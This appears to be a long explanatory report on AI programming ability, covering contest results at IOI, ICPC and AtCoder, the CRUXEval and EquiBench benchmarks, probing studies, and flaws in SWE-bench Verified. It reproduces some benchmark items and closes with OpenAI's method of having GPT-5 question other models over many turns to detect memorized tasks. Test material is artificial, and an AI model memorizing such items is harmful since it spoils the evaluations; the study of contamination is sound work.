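Heuristic problems, such as planning short routes for a fleet of delivery vans, have no answer that anyone can prove to be the best in the time available. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking uses new inputs and each contestant's last submission, so tuning a program to the inputs used during the contest does not help.

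### Gold medals and a narrow defeat in 2025

OpenAI's 2024 IOI system, which used a heavily fine-tuned model and an elaborate hand-built procedure, reached the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal. In 2025 the company entered a general reasoning model that it had not adapted to the contest, and used another model and a simple rule to choose which programs to submit. This system reached the 98th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). Five of the 330 human contestants did better.

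At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said that the system received the problems in the same PDF as the teams. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and it solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. GPT-5 and an experimental model generated the programs, and OpenAI had trained neither specifically for the ICPC.

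Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The ICPC has scheduled its 2026 World Finals for April 2027, so there is no newer result.

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won AtCoder's heuristic final in 2025 with 1.81 trillion points. OpenAI's model scored 1.65 trillion, a difference of 9.5%. The model worked for ten hours without human help and led for most of that time. The contest left Dębiak "completely exhausted", according to Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025).

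Before the next final, an agent from Sakana AI came first in a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 people. The company says the agent found a new algorithm that did better than the solution the problem setters had intended.

### OpenAI wins both AtCoder finals

In July 2026, OpenAI's systems came first in both finals. The organizers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to favor people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak said the AI still "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

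In the algorithm final, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human contestant scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). AtCoder had offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first. At the ceremony, the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead.

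A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter the algorithm final, and Zheng and colleagues had found that the best models solved none of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said that even six months before the 2026 final, the company's system could not have solved most of the problems set there.

In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour, but this win took longer. Minaiev said that problems D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before. After several failed attempts, the system solved D about three hours into the contest, and it solved E later. Dębiak commented that AI used to either find the answer quickly or be completely helpless, and that this is no longer the case.

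People and the system did not find the same problems hard. The system solved problem C quickly, but no person solved it. Nobody solved E either, so based on the points for each problem in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the runner-up's 4,300 points can only have come from A, B and D. At least one person therefore solved a problem that had held the system up for hours. Some finalists may have skipped C to work on D, which was worth 1,000 points more.

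OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals in both years, and Google and OpenAI sponsor the ICPC. This is a reason to be careful with the companies' own descriptions of the events, but AtCoder set the problems and judged the programs. Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness, which is software that runs the model and lets it use more computing power on a problem. The Decoder gives no figure for how much computing power the system used.

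### NVIDIA's system at the IOI

Ficek and colleagues give much more detail about their own system, which they ran during IOI 2026. Their model, Ultra-CC, has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. They trained it further on solutions that another model had written, with its reasoning, to past contest problems. The model then works with a procedure called GenCorrect, which has five rounds:

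1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
2. The system discards programs that do not compile and sorts the rest into ten groups by the similarity of their text. It submits one program from each group.
3. The judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. In the next round, the model sees these scores and some of the earlier programs. It chooses a subtask that is still missing points and writes new programs for it.

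Submitting ten programs in each of five rounds uses all 50 submissions that the IOI allows. For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues raised the number of programs in the last round to 1,000. The model wrote generators for test inputs and a script that ranked the programs by how they behaved on those inputs. The system then submitted the top ten.

The system scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). A gold medal required 361.12. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that outscored the best human on a set of IOI problems.

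The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the contestants and used the same submission platform. It had no internet access and could submit at most once a minute. Like the contestants, it could run code locally. But it was not an official entrant and the IOI did not supervise the run, so the only evidence that it kept to these limits is NVIDIA's own account.

After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard version of GenCorrect five more times on the same problems. It averaged 521.7 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain the lead over the best human, although at least one run fell slightly short of Xu's score. The live score was within this range, so it is unclear how much the special final round and the other contest-specific changes helped.

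The system had far more computing power than the human contestants. It used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips and could generate as many as 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 in total. Ficek and colleagues accepted a less accurate model in order to generate more programs. They stored the model's numbers at lower precision and had it predict several tokens at a time, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score on IOI 2025 with one program per problem from 59.4% to 52.8% of the maximum. They describe the result as a comparison under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

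### How much comes from the model

IOI 2025 scores show the separate contributions of further training and repeated attempts. Ficek and colleagues tested a general version of Ultra-CC and a small model, Nano-CC, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. The gold medal threshold was 438.3 points.

| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
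| After training on worked solutions, one program | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one program | 291 | Not done |
| After the first round, 10 submissions | 361 | 344 |
| After the fifth round, 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |

Further training more than doubled the small model's score, and almost all of that gain came from the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only programs that earned full marks, added 11 points. GenCorrect added another 177. With one program per problem, Nano-CC was about 150 points short of a gold medal, so the headline score of 468 reflects both the model and GenCorrect.

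More attempts raise the score partly because the IOI awards points for individual subtasks. GenCorrect prompts the model to write each program for a single subtask. Ten programs can then earn points on different subtasks, even if none solves the whole problem.

The procedure still depends heavily on the model. The original small model scored only 272 when it wrote 200 programs per problem and the best result on each subtask counted. After further training, it scored 461 with the same method. Generating many programs helps only if the model sometimes writes a good one, and training made good ones much more common.

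The 461 points also help explain what the feedback does. Nano-CC reached almost the same score without seeing any scores from the judge as it did with GenCorrect, but only when 200 programs per problem counted, four times the IOI limit. Ultra-CC scored 505 this way and 502 with GenCorrect. Feedback and selection seem mainly to have let the models reach such scores with 50 submissions per problem. The comparison is imperfect because GenCorrect generates up to 1,000 programs over its five rounds.

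Correction helped less at the 2025 ICPC, where the judge reports only whether a program is correct. Over five rounds, the average number of problems solved rose from 8.6 to 9.4 for Nano-CC and from 9.0 to 9.6 for Ultra-CC. Ficek and colleagues suggest that this feedback gives the model less information than the IOI's subtask scores.

The IOI 2025 scores are less reliable than those from 2026. Ficek and colleagues removed the 2025 problems from their own training data, but the model underlying Ultra-CC had already trained on data from after the contest. The 2025 scores may therefore partly reflect recall, while the live result cannot.

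Other open models have made similar gains. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b scored about 244 points on IOI 2025 with one program per problem. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the model reached gold-medal level with a procedure that generates many programs, groups them by behavior and ranks the groups. The score rose steadily with more computing power. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports full marks on IOI 2026 for the open model Kimi K3, using a workflow with separate steps for solving, reviewing and verifying.

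The strongest general models no longer need a judge's feedback to get full marks. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100% on 18 problems from three years of the contest, as of 29 October 2026. Each model could write and run its own tests but had to submit a single program without learning its score. The 2026 problems came out after the models' training, so memory cannot explain the full marks on that year's set. Running the models cost about $5 to $7 per problem. Kimi K3 scored only 48.9% on the same benchmark. That score is not directly comparable with its full marks on the 2026 problems alone, but the gap suggests that the workflow around a weaker model can still matter a great deal.

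Such differences in conditions can also make an AI system look worse than it is. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), an AI solver scored below the average contestant on all but one IOI task. It submitted one program at a time without feedback, while each contestant's score combined the best results from all their submissions.

### What the results say about programming ability

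Memorized answers cannot explain the live results, because the problems were secret. The systems had learned from many past problems, including 22,000 in NVIDIA's training collection, and some of the methods they used were probably familiar. Human finalists also prepare by learning from old problems.

Weak tests are an unlikely explanation too. OpenAI's first submission was correct for 11 of the 12 ICPC problems, so few of its successes there depended on repeated attempts. At AtCoder, none of the 12 finalists had a program accepted for problem C or E, which would be surprising if those tests were easy to pass. IOI tests must also reject slow programs, because the points for the harder subtasks depend on efficiency.

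These contests are therefore strong evidence of understanding in the practical sense, even on new and difficult problems. They are weaker evidence of how the systems solve those problems because, as with AlphaCode, the final score does not show the many programs that failed. This objection applies less to OpenAI's correct first submissions at the ICPC, although that system also chose among several candidates before submitting.

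Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming. A contest problem states exactly what the program must do, how large the input can be and how long the program may run. The program is usually short and does not have to fit into existing software. During an IOI session, the judge also reports which subtasks a program has solved, and GenCorrect uses these reports to decide what to work on next. A user who complains that a calendar loses events provides none of this information, and a programmer may have to find out what the software should do before there is anything to test.

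## CRUXEval: predicting what a program does

Half of CRUXEval, a benchmark from January 2024, tests whether a model can predict what a finished program returns, as LiveCodeBench's code execution task does. Such tasks test reading code separately, because writing a correct program doesn't necessarily show that a model can read one. The results bear on an older argument about whether a model that learns only from text could learn to execute code at all.

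### Could a model learn execution from text?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on the text of programs could not learn what they do. They distinguish form, which is text as it appears on the page, from meaning, which connects the text to something outside it. For a Java program, they take the meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They then imagine training a model on all the valid Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and asking it to run a program. They argue that it would fail because nothing in its training data connects code with results, and that more code would not help. They admit that the test is unfair to such a model, but say the unfairness shows what the training data lacks.

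Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn from the tests included in code on GitHub, such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5`, which connect code with results. But they argue that tests are partly a record of meaning, so the model would no longer be learning from form alone, and that its developers would have to equip it to recognize and interpret tests.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examined mathematically how much a learner could get from such assertions. Their hypothetical learner can query an oracle to find out whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must turn each expression into a representation that later shows, without the oracle, which expressions are equal.

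This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as `2 + 6` does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one that the oracle marks as equal to the expression. It stops at the same string for all expressions with the same value, so the string's position in the order can represent that value.

Python does not meet this condition, because a variable `x` can be 2 in one place and 5 in another. Merrill and colleagues illustrate the problem with a family of Python-like languages that differ only in a hidden constant M, which may be infinite. In each language, a function `leq()` returns whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` equals `True` for n = 10, 500 and 2,000, and the oracle answers yes each time. These answers fit both an infinite M and an M of 2,001, but the two languages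 give different results for n = 2,001. The same ambiguity remains after any finite number of questions, so no learner can succeed for every language in the family.

The proof assumes that the learner does not know M in advance and that even one wrong answer on an enormous number counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues point out that the task is possible for any single known M, and that a learner who only has to handle numbers up to some limit can find what it needs with a few questions. They also note that their definition does not allow occasional mistakes, which people make too. The theorem shows that assertions are not enough in some conceivable languages, but it leaves open whether a model can learn ordinary Python well enough to predict what most programs do.

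Besides bare code, real models also learn from tutorials, forum answers and docstrings, which often show what a piece of code returns. The strict form of Bender and Koller's argument therefore does not apply to these models, so a model that predicts outputs well does not refute it. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) discussed the same question for ordinary language in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They found no definitive reason why such models could never achieve understanding, but also no guarantee that they could.

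### How CRUXEval works

To build *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had the model Code Llama 34B write 102,000 Python functions and several inputs for each. Each function was built around a standard operation on text, lists or dictionaries. They ran the functions to get the true outputs. Then they removed functions that were long or slow, gave random results, or needed difficult arithmetic, and picked 800 of the rest at random. These functions are 3 to 13 lines long, and a good programmer should be able to work each one out in about a minute without taking notes.

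In output prediction, the model gets a function and an input and has to give the output. In input prediction, it gets the function and an output and has to find any input that produces it. This is one of the functions, with its variables renamed:

```python
def f(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    for i in range(1 - n, 0):
        xs.append(xs[i])
    return xs
```

Negative positions count from the end of a list, so `xs[-1]` is the last item. If the input is `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, then `n` is 5 and the loop runs four times, adding one item each time.

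| i | List before the step | Item at position i, added to the end |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 | 6 |
| −3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 | 3 |
| −2 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 | 6 |

The output is `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`. GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, which is what the function would return if it read from an unchanged copy of the original list. The answer follows the function's general logic but doesn't account for the list growing during the loop, which shifts every position counted from the end.

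Input prediction for the same function requires reasoning backward from the output. The function leaves the original items unchanged and turns a list of n items into one of 2n − 1, so the input for a nine-item output must be the first five items of that output. GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1]`, which would produce a list of only five items.

### Scores then and now

In early 2024, GPT-4 answering directly gave the correct output for 63% of the functions and a correct input for 67%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 82% on outputs and 75% on inputs. Code Llama 34B scored about 45% to 50% on each task. Even with written reasoning, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts on 54 of the output problems, so chance alone does not explain its remaining errors.

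One of these problems resembles the renaming experiments. A function takes two arguments, `prefix` and `s`, and removes `s` from the start of `prefix`, the reverse of what the names suggest. GPT-4 instead removed `prefix` from the start of `s`. Gu and colleagues suspect that the name misled it.

By September 2025, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team had reached 94.3% on output prediction, according to the team's report, *CWM* (2025). CRUXEval therefore has little room left to separate strong models on this task. A study discussed below reported lower scores, 86.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.8% for Gemini 3. Gemini 3's score is below what GPT-4 achieved two years earlier, so the test conditions, such as the prompt's 1,000-token limit on explanations, are more likely to be the cause than the model's ability.

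Newer tests extend the idea. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CRUXEval-X, which translates the Python functions into 19 other languages and shows that models trained mainly on Python often do poorly in other languages. It also describes a score, Incremental Consistency, that penalizes a model for getting one question about a program wrong and then correctly answering a later question that depends on it.

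### Why writing and predicting came apart

WizardCoder 34B is a version of Code Llama 34B trained further on programming exercises and answers from OpenAI's models. This training raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but WizardCoder did no better than Code Llama on CRUXEval. Phind, another model built on Code Llama, showed the same pattern. The small model Phi-1 beat most larger models on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval.

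Gu and colleagues conclude that these models had learned to write short functions without learning to reason about what code does. The exercises probably taught them to turn a description into a typical solution, which is what HumanEval tests. Most of CRUXEval's functions have no purpose, which makes them harder to recognize, so a model has to follow the steps instead of guessing the output from a familiar use. Memorization is another possible explanation. Jain and colleagues later suspected that the extra training data of such models was too close to HumanEval, in which case part of the gain didn't reflect better skill at writing code.

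Among models without this kind of extra training, those that scored higher on HumanEval generally scored higher on CRUXEval as well. This suggests the two skills are related, but training aimed at one benchmark can raise the score on it without raising the score on the other.

Gu and colleagues also trained Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 examples of functions with inputs and outputs, half of them using the benchmark's own functions with different inputs. The model became about as accurate as GPT-4 answering directly, but its accuracy leveled off below 70%. Even training on the same functions did not teach it to execute them reliably, at least when the training showed only the final results.

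### Five edits that leave the behavior unchanged

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, made five kinds of edit to programs from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench to see whether models' predictions stayed the same:

- renaming a variable, for example from `sum` to `uoWIfiQc`;
- reversing a comparison, so that `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`;
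- swapping the two branches of an if-else statement and negating its condition;
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop;
- unrolling a loop, which means moving its last one or two rounds out of the loop and writing them out separately.

A model that made a wrong prediction was usually told so and could try again, up to five times. For the 479 LiveCodeBench programs, experts also judged whether the explanations behind the right answers followed the program correctly. The table covers five of the nine models. The "flawed reasoning" column is a percentage of each model's right answers, and the other columns are percentages of the programs.

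| Model | Right, original code | Flawed reasoning | Right, renamed | Right, `for` to `while` | Right, unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 55.1 | 46.8 | 34.4 | 9.4 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 16.1 | 62.4 | 40.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 10.3 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 0.2 | 98.5 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 29.6 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with scores falling by up to 70 points when loops are unrolled. Most of this fall is probably an artifact, because the percentages appear to be shares of all programs, including those with no loop to unroll. All nine models, weak and strong, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score after unrolling, on both benchmarks. If unrolling confused the models, it should have hurt some much more than others. The simplest explanation is that only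 about 30% of the programs could be unrolled.

A random name should not make a program easier, so the higher scores after renaming also need an explanation. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska created up to two edited versions of each program. If a right answer on either version counted as a success, the models had an extra chance on the edited programs. This would also affect the finding that SemCoder solved 36.5% of the LiveCodeBench programs only in an edited form. A fair comparison would run the original program as many times as the edited versions.

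Gemini 3's results still show some real instability. GPT-5.2 solved 98.5% of the programs after renaming, so nearly all must have had a renamed version. Gemini 3 had solved every original but failed on about 30% of the renamed programs. By the same reasoning, at least 72.4% of the programs had a version with a converted loop, and Gemini 3 solved only 55.3%. Either Gemini 3 was sensitive to these edits or something else went wrong, such as answers running past the five-minute limit. The figures give no clear evidence that GPT-5.2 is fragile.

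About half of the right answers from some small models came with an explanation that did not follow the program, while for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 this happened about once in 479 programs. A right output is therefore weak evidence that a small model from 2024 followed the program, but much better evidence that a strong model did. However, LiveCodeBench was public before GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 came out, so their training data may have included some of the programs.

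The experts' standard also seems to have been lenient. One example published as sound reasoning after feedback involves a function that checks whether "a" is an acronym of the words "an" and "apple". GraniteCode first answered `True`. After feedback that this was wrong, it switched to `False`, the only other possible answer, but its new explanation gave the words' first letters as "an" instead of "aa". In another example, Llama 3.2 correctly changed its answer to 7 but listed only six points. The real share of flawed explanations may therefore be higher for the models that relied on second attempts.

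### Are these two programs the same?

Equivalence tests go beyond output prediction, which concerns only a single input.

Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, based a test on two routine steps that compilers use to simplify code. Copy propagation removes a variable that merely holds the same value as another. Constant folding replaces a calculation whose result is already known, such as `3 - 1`, with the result. Laneve and colleagues applied these steps backward, adding needless copies and calculations to 11 short Python programs. For example, `return 2 * w` could become:

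```python
t = w
k = 3 - 1
return k * t
```

Seven chatbots, tested through their ordinary chat interfaces in early 2025, had to decide whether each edited version was equivalent to the original. They wrongly rejected about 41% of the equivalent versions when given no hint, and about 29% when the prompt named the two kinds of edit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and Gemini 2.0 Flash worst. The chatbots recognized 76% of the versions with added calculations, 69% of those with added copies, and 49% of those with both.

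When Laneve and colleagues mixed in versions with a small bug, the chatbots correctly rejected 93% of them, but without a hint they also rejected 46% of the correct versions in the same prompts. A chatbot that called every pair different would catch every bug without reading any code, so results on correct and faulty versions need to be considered together. Across both, the chatbots were right 76% of the time without the hint and 82% with it.

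Laneve and colleagues traced some of the errors to how Python handles assignment. The statement `b = a` copies a number but only gives a list a second name, so a later change to the list `b` also changes `a`. Most of the chatbots confused the two cases, but all of them correctly judged every version of a program that rotates a point in space, which involves only numbers. With just 11 programs, results like these depend heavily on which programs the researchers chose.

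EquiBench, the benchmark of program pairs by Li and colleagues, is much larger, with 2,400 pairs in six categories. Half of the pairs in each category are equivalent. Automatic tools produced most of them:

| Pairs | How the equivalent versions differ | Average length in lines |
|---|---|---|
| C programs | One has had code with no effect removed | 541 |
| Programs for graphics processors | The same calculation in a different order or with different use of memory | 437 |
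| Processor instructions | A search program has found a faster version and proved it equivalent | 14 |
| Python contest solutions (three categories) | Different algorithm, different variable names, or both | 35 to 82 |

Of 17 models tested in early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, answering 78.0% of questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Renaming alone was the easiest change, and the best model scored 91.2% on it. The highest scores in the two hardest categories were 62.3% and 68.8%.

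Here too, the models tended to label programs as different when their structure had changed a lot. On the programs for graphics processors, o3-mini scored 59.0%. The non-equivalent pairs came from unrelated calculations, so they should have been easy to reject. If o3-mini rejected all of them, it recognized only 18% of the equivalent pairs.

A person would also struggle to compare two C programs of 541 lines, so errors there may reflect the amount of code as well as a poor grasp of it. Length does not explain errors on the pairs of processor instructions, which average 14 lines. Some labels for the Python pairs with different algorithms may also be wrong, because Li and colleagues treated two solutions as equivalent if a contest site had accepted both, and the studies of APPS and CodeContests showed that tests sometimes accept wrong programs. A model that correctly judged such a pair not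 equivalent could therefore lose points.

Both equivalence tests used models from early 2025 or before, which are far behind those of late 2026. They show that models that could write many correct programs still had trouble judging whether two programs always give the same output for the same input, and that a bias toward answering "different" accounted for much of this difficulty.

### Looking inside a small model

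All of these tests score a model's answers. Jin and Rinard instead looked inside a model for a record of the program's state, using the grid-world robot described earlier. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs. Each program was a list of 6 to 10 commands, such as "move" or "turn right", without loops or conditions. It came with five pairs of grids showing the world before and after it ran. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new grid pairs.

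The model apparently learned what programs look like before it learned what they do. For the first half of training it mostly repeated itself, and about 10% of its programs were correct. Over the next quarter its programs became as varied as the real ones, but only 25% were correct. In the last quarter the share of correct programs rose to over 90%, while their variety hardly changed.

The probes for the robot's state also improved over that last stage. As a control, Jin and Rinard trained other probes on two sets of altered meanings, one with left and right swapped and one in which all five commands have new effects, so that "move" turns the robot left, for example. These are the average accuracies at the end of training, in percent.

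| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (the simplest) | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the true meanings, which counts against the idea that the model stored only the commands. But the differences are much smaller than the accuracies. The two-layer probe still reached 76.1% when all the commands had false meanings, so it must have worked out much of the answer itself. Reporting 82.3% alone would therefore greatly overstate what the control supports. The small drop when left and right are swapped is less of a problem, because the swap mostly mirrors the robot's path, and a probe could easily convert one path into the other.

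The control also doesn't rule out another explanation. The model's prompt includes the grid after the program has run, which shows where the robot ends up under the true meanings. A probe might use a stored copy of that grid to guess the robot's position near the end of the program, but the copy wouldn't help under false meanings. Probes would then do better with the true meanings even if the model never tracked the robot step by step.

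Jin and Rinard also report that the model's states predict where the robot will be after commands that the model has not yet written, but the evidence is weak. Two commands ahead, the best probe was right 77.3% of the time, while assuming that nothing changes would be right 75.6% of the time. One command ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption.

The experiment still answers part of Bender and Koller's argument. They said that a model would need special equipment to learn from examples of inputs and outputs. Jin and Rinard's model was an ordinary language model, trained to predict the next token in text containing such examples, and it learned to write programs that worked. It did not learn from program text alone, because every program came with its results. The evidence comes from a language with five commands, and it does not show that a large model has similar internal states for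 Python, or that Jin and Rinard's model used its own states when it wrote programs. Jin and Rinard cite an experiment that tested such use for the board game Othello. Researchers changed a model's internal record of the board, and its next moves fitted the changed board.

### Training on execution traces

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is the open model that scored 94.3% on CRUXEval. Most models are given code as text during the main part of their training, but CWM was also given records of what happened when the code ran. Meta's team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of the local variables before and after each line. CWM learned to predict these records one step at a time from the program and a starting point. The team also had another model rewrite 75 million traces in ordinary language, so that CWM could use the same information when it reasons in words.

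This kind of training supplies what the imaginary Java model lacked, so CWM's success is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument. The success also fits the earlier failure to get Code Llama past 70%, because Gu and colleagues had trained that model only on final results. They suggested including the state after each step, and CWM's training did so on a far larger scale. But CWM was also trained extensively in reasoning, so its CRUXEval score does not show how much the traces contributed. Many of the traced functions were probably similar to CRUXEval's, so the score of 94.3% measures a skill that CWM was directly trained in.

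Meta's team hoped that learning what code does would also make the model better at writing it. CWM solved 68.6% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems, a strong result for an open model of its size in 2025. This result is consistent with that hope but does not confirm it, because isolating the effect of the traces would require a comparison with the same model trained without them. *CWM* describes its evidence on this point as early.

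### Written reasoning and slow execution

By Bender and Koller's standard, a system that has learned the meaning of a programming language can execute code in it. A model that correctly traces new programs, writing out each step before it answers, has therefore learned what the language's operations mean by that standard. It may still seem to be doing only what a Python interpreter does, much more slowly and with more mistakes, and few people would say that an interpreter understands the programs it runs. But tracing is also part of how people understand programs, and Jin and Rinard cite studies that link beginners' skill at tracing code to their ability to explain it.

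A programmer, however, can work out that the output of the list function from CRUXEval always has 2n − 1 items, while an interpreter can only run the function. A model has to draw conclusions like this to find an input efficiently or to judge whether two programs are equivalent. If written reasoning were mostly slow execution, it should help more with predicting outputs than with these other tasks, and in the early experiments it did. It raised GPT-4's score by 19 points on output prediction but only 8 on input prediction, and it did not improve GPT-3.5's input predictions. Li and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step barely helped on EquiBench.

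Newer models probably use written reasoning for more than tracing. The best model on EquiBench, o3-mini, had been trained to reason at length before answering. In the AtCoder and IOI results, systems that reason this way solved new problems where there was no program to trace.

A program too long to trace would separate the two abilities. To trace the loop in `total` for n = 1,000,000, a model would have to write out a million additions, while a model that recognizes what the loop computes can use the formula to get 500,000,500,000 directly. That formula is well known, so a real test would need loops with less familiar shortcuts. CRUXEval excludes such long programs by design. Its functions are short enough to follow step by step, so a high score on output prediction could come either from careful tracing or from understanding what the function does in general.

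## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: repairing real repositories

A model can trace CRUXEval's short functions line by line, but a real software project is too large for that. To repair one, a programmer has to find the few files that matter and work out how the rest of the project depends on them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on this work with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI published a checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, and Scale AI published a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, in 2025. AI companies have used scores on both to promote new models. In 2026 OpenAI audited both and stopped recommending either.

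### From a GitHub issue to a task

A GitHub issue is a public report of a fault or a request for a change. Developers usually resolve it with a pull request, a proposed set of edits that often includes new tests. SWE-bench uses issues that developers had already resolved, and takes each project's code as it stood before the fix. The code change in the pull request is the reference solution, called the gold patch, and the tests in the pull request are used to check attempted fixes.

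OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task has two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch, and the other passes both before and after it is applied. A model's patch must pass every test in both sets.

The developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can unfairly reject a different one. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. A natural fix would be to make the setting work. The hidden test instead requires a warning that the setting is unused and due for removal, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a pull request discussion that the model cannot see.

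### How 1,699 tasks became 500

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings and dropped every task rated 2 or 3, or with any other major fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total.

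The review left about 539 tasks, from which OpenAI selected 500, keeping as many of the time-consuming ones as possible and drawing the rest at random. Reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

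### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

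That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 regularly solved those tasks, their tests probably don't reject most correct answers, but they may accept wrong ones.

OpenAI found narrow tests, which require a particular implementation, in 49 of the 82 tasks. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. In the issue, a user asks for pylint's diagrams to show declared types, as in `a : String`. The developers' fix adds a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by that name, which the issue never mentions. If a patch produces correct diagrams but doesn't define a function with that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run.

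Another 26 tasks had wide tests, which check behavior that the task description does not specify. One of these tasks involves sympy, an algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The task was to fix a bug that made the function miss x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers' pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug described in the task but failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

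If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that. But OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some models may still pass a few. For example, a model can pass the pylint tests by guessing or remembering the helper's name.

### What the models remembered

To look for memorized tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests. It could change its approach over 15 turns and write the first words of the other model's reply. One judge model rated how much new information about the task the questioned model revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the published examples by hand.

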